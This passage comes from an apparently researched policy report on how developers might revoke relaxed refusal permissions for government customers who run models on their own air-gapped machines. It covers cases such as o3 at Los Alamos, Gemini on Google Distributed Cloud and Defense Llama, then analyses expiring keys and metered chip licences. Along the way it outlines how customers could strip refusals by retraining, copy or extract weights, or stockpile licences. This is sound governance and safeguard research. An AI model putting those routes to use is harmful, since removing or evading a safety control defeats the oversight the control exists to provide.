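Restored refusals may not last if somebody trains the model again. An agency might retrain the model to teach it the agency's terminology, for example, and weaken the refusals without meaning to. Training through an adapter slows the damage but doesn't prevent it. When Guo and colleagues trained the standard Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples through an adapter, it answered 2.4% of harmful requests, compared with 75.4% after full retraining. After 5,000 examples, the adapter version answered 44.8%.

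A customer that has the weights and the ability to train the model can also undo restored refusals deliberately.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers one reason trained behaviour can be unstable. Researchers trained models in one direction and then reversed the training, and the models quickly returned to their starting behaviour, however long the first stage had lasted. This happened whether the first stage had made them safer or less safe. The effect could help a developer restore refusals in a model that had them before the relaxation, but refusals added to a model originally trained without them could fade.

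Researchers have tried to build safeguards that withstand later training, but their claims have often been too optimistic. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests applied to 21 open models, notes that these researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Such safeguards might protect restored refusals during a short round of ordinary training, but a model developer can't yet rely on them against a customer that wants to remove the refusals.

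## Models installed on the customer's own machines, and licences that expire

A government that runs a model on its own machines can usually keep a relaxed permission for as long as it keeps the weights. It can decline a stricter replacement or, if it has the skills, retrain one to remove the restored refusals. Some suppliers now limit this control by locking the weights inside protected hardware. Researchers have also proposed licences that would expire even on a machine with no outside connection.

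### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain US nuclear weapons, announced that OpenAI would install one of its reasoning models on the lab's Venado supercomputer. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft on the installation, and scientists from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model.

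In May 2025, OpenAI representatives accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The supercomputer, Venado, later moved to a classified network, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed on 28 August that o3 was running there.

The o3 weights are on Venado, a government machine in a laboratory that a contractor, Triad National Security, manages for the National Nuclear Security Administration. The lab's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't send an update. A newer model would presumably arrive the way o3 did, and the lab would decide whether to install it. The lab also decides who can use the machine. When Venado moved to the classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access.

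OpenAI and the lab don't appear to have published the licence. It isn't publicly known whether o3 needs a renewed licence to keep running, or whether the lab must delete the weights when the partnership ends. They also haven't said whether the lab's copy refuses fewer requests than the public version, and officials did not let Vox's reporter question it. A relaxed version is plausible, because scientists who study nuclear weapons may need answers that the public shouldn't get.

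If OpenAI did relax the model's refusals, it would need the lab's help to restore them. The lab might be reluctant, since Gary Grider, who directs its high-performance computing, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". OpenAI could ask for this when the lab replaces the computer, which now happens every three to five years on average. But the lab could probably copy the old weights to the new machine unless the licence or a technical lock prevented it.

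OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon is cloud-only, so the company's practice at Los Alamos doesn't carry over to every government customer.

### Gemini on an air-gapped cloud

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software in a customer's own data centre. One version stays connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped, which a Google datasheet describes as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". Google announced in April 2025 that Gemini would be available on both (Shirodkar, 2025). The US government has authorised the air-gapped version for Secret and Top Secret work. It isn't publicly known whether Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon uses the air-gapped version.

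In the air-gapped version, the weights are stored in the customer's data centre. Google says that to install the software, someone downloads it on a computer with internet access, copies it to a portable drive and carries the drive inside. The installer then computes a checksum, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, and compares it with the expected one. Updates presumably take the same route. Google, a partner company or both can operate the system, so a Google employee might do the installation, but only if the customer lets them in.

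If Google relaxed Gemini's filters for an agency on such a system, it would need the operator to reset them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google's software includes tools that let customers detect harmful content and enforce their own policies. An agency that controls those tools may be able to loosen a filter without asking Google.

Google's overview of the air-gapped version doesn't mention a licence that the customer must renew to keep Gemini running, or what happens to the weights when a contract ends. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini on its servers with a "per-server license", but that term describes the pricing. A contract can limit a licence to one server and one year without any mechanism to stop the model from running after the year ends.

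Air-gapped machines already contain some files that expire. In July, Google (2026) released an update that helps operators of its air-gapped appliance renew expiring Secure Boot certificates, which a computer uses at start-up to check that its software is genuine. These certificates guard against tampering rather than enforce a contract, but their renewal is evidence that operators can replace an expiring file on a disconnected machine as part of ordinary maintenance.

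Google has some influence over an agency that wants newer models, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov. In April 2026, Google was still adding Gemini models to both versions.

### Defense Llama and Meta's licence

Scale AI, a US company that supplies training data and software, further trained Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3 for national security work such as planning military operations. Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) announced that the model would be available only in controlled US government environments, through the company's Donovan platform. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that military and intelligence staff were already trying it on classified networks.

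Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), like the policy for Llama 3, prohibits military, warfare and espionage applications. In November 2024, Meta made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors. Defense Llama therefore depends on a relaxed permission from Meta, as well as on whatever Scale changed in the weights.

Meta has no part in running Defense Llama. Before its users could get a newer Llama, Scale would have to adapt it, and whoever operates the classified network would have to allow it onto the network. If Scale controls its platform on that network, it might be able to withdraw the adapted model on its own. Scale has not said publicly who controls the platform.

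Llama does not need a renewed licence to run. The licence for Llama 3.1 requires users to follow the law and Meta's use policy. Meta may terminate the licence if a user breaches its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta and Scale may have agreed different terms for defence work.

If Meta sends a termination notice on Monday, the military server can still load the same file on Tuesday, and the model will answer as before. The file contains only numbers, and the program that reads them doesn't check whether Meta still permits their use. Meta now has a legal claim, but to pursue it, Meta would have to learn that somebody was still using the model on a network it can't inspect.

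US law limits what that claim could achieve. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner can seek money from the federal government for unauthorised use, but can't get an order to stop it. The section also covers contractors acting with the government's authorisation. Whether copyright protects model weights at all is also unsettled. Meta might have a better contract claim against Scale, but a judgment against Scale wouldn't delete a copy on a military server. Even if everyone deleted the model, an agency could find another public copy of Llama 3 and adapt it again.

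### Mistral and the French armed forces

France has chosen on-premises delivery partly to avoid depending on a supplier. Its armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in January 2026, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement, which covers the armed forces and related bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission. Mistral said it would install its products on "France's own infrastructure" and fine-tune models on defence data.

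Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the contract runs for three years from December 2025 and allows both on-premises and private cloud installations. The ministry would normally decide when to install updates on machines it runs itself. The published accounts don't say whether it may keep using the models after the contract ends.

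Whether Mistral can end the ministry's legal right to use a model could depend on the model. Mistral has released some of its models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants "irrevocable" copyright permission. If the ministry uses one of those and keeps to the licence, Mistral can't end that right. For a model that Mistral trained privately for the ministry, it would depend on what the two sides agreed.

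Mistral promised the ministry full control over critical data and technologies, so it would be hard for the company to also insist on a licence key that stops the model unless Mistral renews it.

### Weights locked inside protected hardware

Google sells Gemini for the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud, where it runs on a server that the customer owns but can't fully inspect. The customer maintains the server, and Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Google says this protects the weights while they are in use.

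The server regularly sends Google evidence of what software it is running, a process called remote attestation. If this "heartbeat" stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down and stay off until it resumes, according to Google's technical documentation.

An agency therefore can't keep using a Gemini model with relaxed permissions by disconnecting the server from the network. Google could presumably stop the model by refusing to answer the heartbeat, though the documentation discusses only lost connections. Google also manages the software, so it may be able to install a stricter model and leave the server running. But this version needs a constant internet connection, so it can't run on an air-gapped network.

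Cirrascale, a US cloud company that lists defence among its markets, announced a disconnected alternative in April 2026. It offers Gemini in connected or fully air-gapped form. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the weights stay in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). He said that if somebody tampers with the protections, the machine shuts down and records the violation, and the customer has to send it back.

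A customer gets a new version of Gemini by briefly connecting its server to Google through a private line. If the customer's security rules forbid that, Cirrascale erases the old server and replaces it with one that contains the new model. Erasing and replacing the server gives the developer unusually good assurance that the old weights are gone, but the customer has to agree to it.

Driggers, who was promoting the product, did not explain how a disconnected server gets the model back after a power cut. The server might keep an encrypted copy and everything needed to decrypt it, which would let an agency restart the model indefinitely. If the server must contact Google or Cirrascale, they could refuse to restore the model. Driggers said the appliance "does time bomb itself if something goes wrong", but he was describing a response to tampering and mentioned no expiry date.

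Protected hardware prevents copying, but it doesn't end a permission on its own, because an agency can leave the server running and keep using the relaxed model. To revoke a permission offline, a developer would also need the server to periodically require something from outside.

### How an expiring key would work

No supplier appears to advertise an air-gapped government model that needs a fresh key from its developer. The connected version of Gemini uses account keys that expire after 14 days, but Google tells customers to generate new ones themselves, so the expiry gives Google no control over permissions.

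Suppose a cyber-defence agency runs a relaxed model for malware analysis on an air-gapped server. The weights on the disk are encrypted, and only the server's protected hardware can open them. An expiring key could work like this:

1. On 1 March, the developer creates a small file that names the server, the relaxed model and an expiry date 180 days later. The file also contains the secret that unlocks the weights, in a form that only this server can read. The developer signs the file with a private key, and a courier carries it in on a drive.
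2. The protected hardware checks the signature with the developer's public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. It then confirms that the file names this server, that the date hasn't passed and that no newer file has replaced it. If everything matches, it decrypts the weights into protected memory. None of this requires a connection.
3. On 28 August, the hardware erases the secret and clears the model from memory. The encrypted weights are still on the disk, but the agency can't run them.
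4. Before that date, the agency sends out a renewal request. The developer can renew the key on the same terms, or sign one that opens only a stricter model. The agency must already have the stricter model on the server or bring it in with the new key.

The developer can revoke the permission by declining to sign another key, without reaching the server or asking the agency to delete anything. However, it can't cancel a key that the server has already accepted, so if the developer learns of misuse on 10 March, the agency can keep using the permission for another 171 days.

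Shorter keys reduce this delay but require more deliveries. If the developer is equally likely to discover misuse on any day, the average wait is half the length of the key:

| Length of key | Deliveries a year | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | About 12 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 90 days | About 4 | 90 days | 45 days |
| 180 days | About 2 | 180 days | 90 days |
| 365 days | 1 | 365 days | About 183 days |

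Delivering a licence renewal every month might be acceptable at a headquarters but impossible on a submarine. The developer also has to discover the misuse, and it couldn't see what happens on an air-gapped server unless the agency sent reports. It could require a usage report before each renewal, but the agency may not be allowed to release one.

### Chips that need periodic authorisation

A disconnected server has to rely on its own clock, which the operator might be able to set back. A licence can reduce this risk by measuring use instead of dates. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) proposed a licence that lets a particular chip run for a fixed number of clock cycles, the basic steps of its operation.

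When the chip starts, it looks for a licence with a valid signature, its own device number and a licence number higher than any it has already used. It records the number so that nobody can use the licence twice, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs 1.5 billion cycles a second, that would last:

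10¹⁵ ÷ (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days

Setting the clock back wouldn't extend a metered allowance. Somebody might still tamper with the meter, so Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. An air-gapped site could request licences by sending its chips' device numbers to the issuer, by email if necessary.

Petrie's licence has no calendar date, so an agency could store unused licences and use them years later, keeping a permission long after the developer had stopped issuing licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the issuer supply more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its old ones.

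These designs are research proposals, meant mainly to help governments control dangerous AI training and chip exports. Petrie wanted a regulator to decide on licences and thought chip makers had a conflict of interest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords and says a chip would shut down or run at reduced capacity when its licence expired. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that issuers could deliver licences on physical media, but warns that somebody might forge them.

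A chip licence is also a crude way to revoke one permission, because when it lapses, the chip stops running every model, including those from other developers. If a key tied to the relaxed weights expired instead, only those weights would stop running.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that chip makers could add a basic version to existing chips within a year through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. More secure hardware would take two to four years. The firmware version would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, but Petrie argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

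That argument is weaker for a government that only wants to run a model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, whereas the Gemini appliance runs on eight. If a state agency extracted the weights from a single protected server, it could run them on ordinary machines that never check a key. The developer could then no longer revoke anything by technical means.

Most agencies would have little reason to break into the server, because they would be breaking a contract with a supplier whose next model they may want, and they could probably buy a permissive model elsewhere. Expiring keys are therefore more useful against an agency that delays a replacement or openly disagrees with the developer than against one prepared to break in.

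### When a key lapses during an operation

A key that expires during an emergency could do harm. If hospitals came under attack on 27 August, the agency's analysts could lose their model the next day. The developer might have refused to renew the key, but a late courier, a damaged server or a bankrupt supplier could also have prevented the renewal.

The Pentagon raised this objection against Anthropic, even though Anthropic had no way to disable Claude Gov during an operation. A developer that controlled an expiring licence key could do so by refusing a renewal that fell due during the operation, so the Pentagon would have better grounds for calling that developer a risk.

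The contract could require the developer to warn the agency 90 days before letting a licence key lapse, which would give the agency time to test another model or finish an operation. The developer could still decline to renew the key, but would have to decide at least 90 days before it expired.

The licence's wording could greatly affect how long revocation takes. Suppose the licence requires 90 days' notice of non-renewal, and the developer discovers misuse when a 180-day key has 89 days left. If the developer has missed the deadline and must issue another full key, the agency keeps the permission for 269 more days. If the developer may issue a one-day key to complete the notice period, the agency keeps it for 90.

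The agency might also want spare keys in a safe in case a courier can't get through. If each spare lasted 180 days from first use, two would extend the permission by almost a year. The developer could prevent this by giving every spare the same fixed end date as the current key. The agency could then use a spare to replace a damaged key, but not to extend the permission.

Another option is to install a stricter model alongside the relaxed one. When the key expires, the server loads the stricter model, which can still do the agency's other work. If the government tested and approved both models before delivery, it couldn't later block the revocation by withholding approval of the stricter one.

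The developer keeps its power under this arrangement only if the relaxed weights are unusable without the key. If the agency can read them, it can keep running the relaxed model instead of switching to the fallback. The fallback also has to remain about as capable as the relaxed model at ordinary tasks. An approved model from two years earlier might fail at so many of them that the agency would resist the switch for reasons unrelated to the permission.

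A narrower design would let only the relaxed permission expire. The developer could install an ordinary model with no expiry date and put the relaxed permission in a separate adapter that needs a key. When the key expires, the ordinary model keeps running without the adapter. A developer could do something similar with a separate low-refusal model, such as the "Mission Models" in the disputed contract document that The Intercept obtained.

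The agency would lose less this way, and the developer might find it easier to refuse a renewal because the rest of the model's functions would keep working. But this wouldn't fully answer the Pentagon's objection, because if analysts need the relaxed permission to stop the attack on the hospitals, a model that can still summarise reports doesn't help them much.

The government might accept an expiring key more readily if the developer didn't control it alone. Petrie suggested that several regulators could sign each licence, with perhaps two thirds of them required for approval. For a government model, the signers might be the developer, the agency and an independent inspector, with any two able to renew the licence. The agency and the inspector could then outvote the developer, which would prevent it from switching off a military tool by itself but also from revoking a permission by itself.

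If only the relaxation expires, the developer also has to protect the ordinary model. An agency that can read and retrain the ordinary model's weights can remove the refusals itself and no longer needs the adapter. The developer could prevent this by keeping those weights in protected hardware that doesn't allow further training. An agency that wants to train the model on its own secret data might reject that condition and choose an open-weight model instead.
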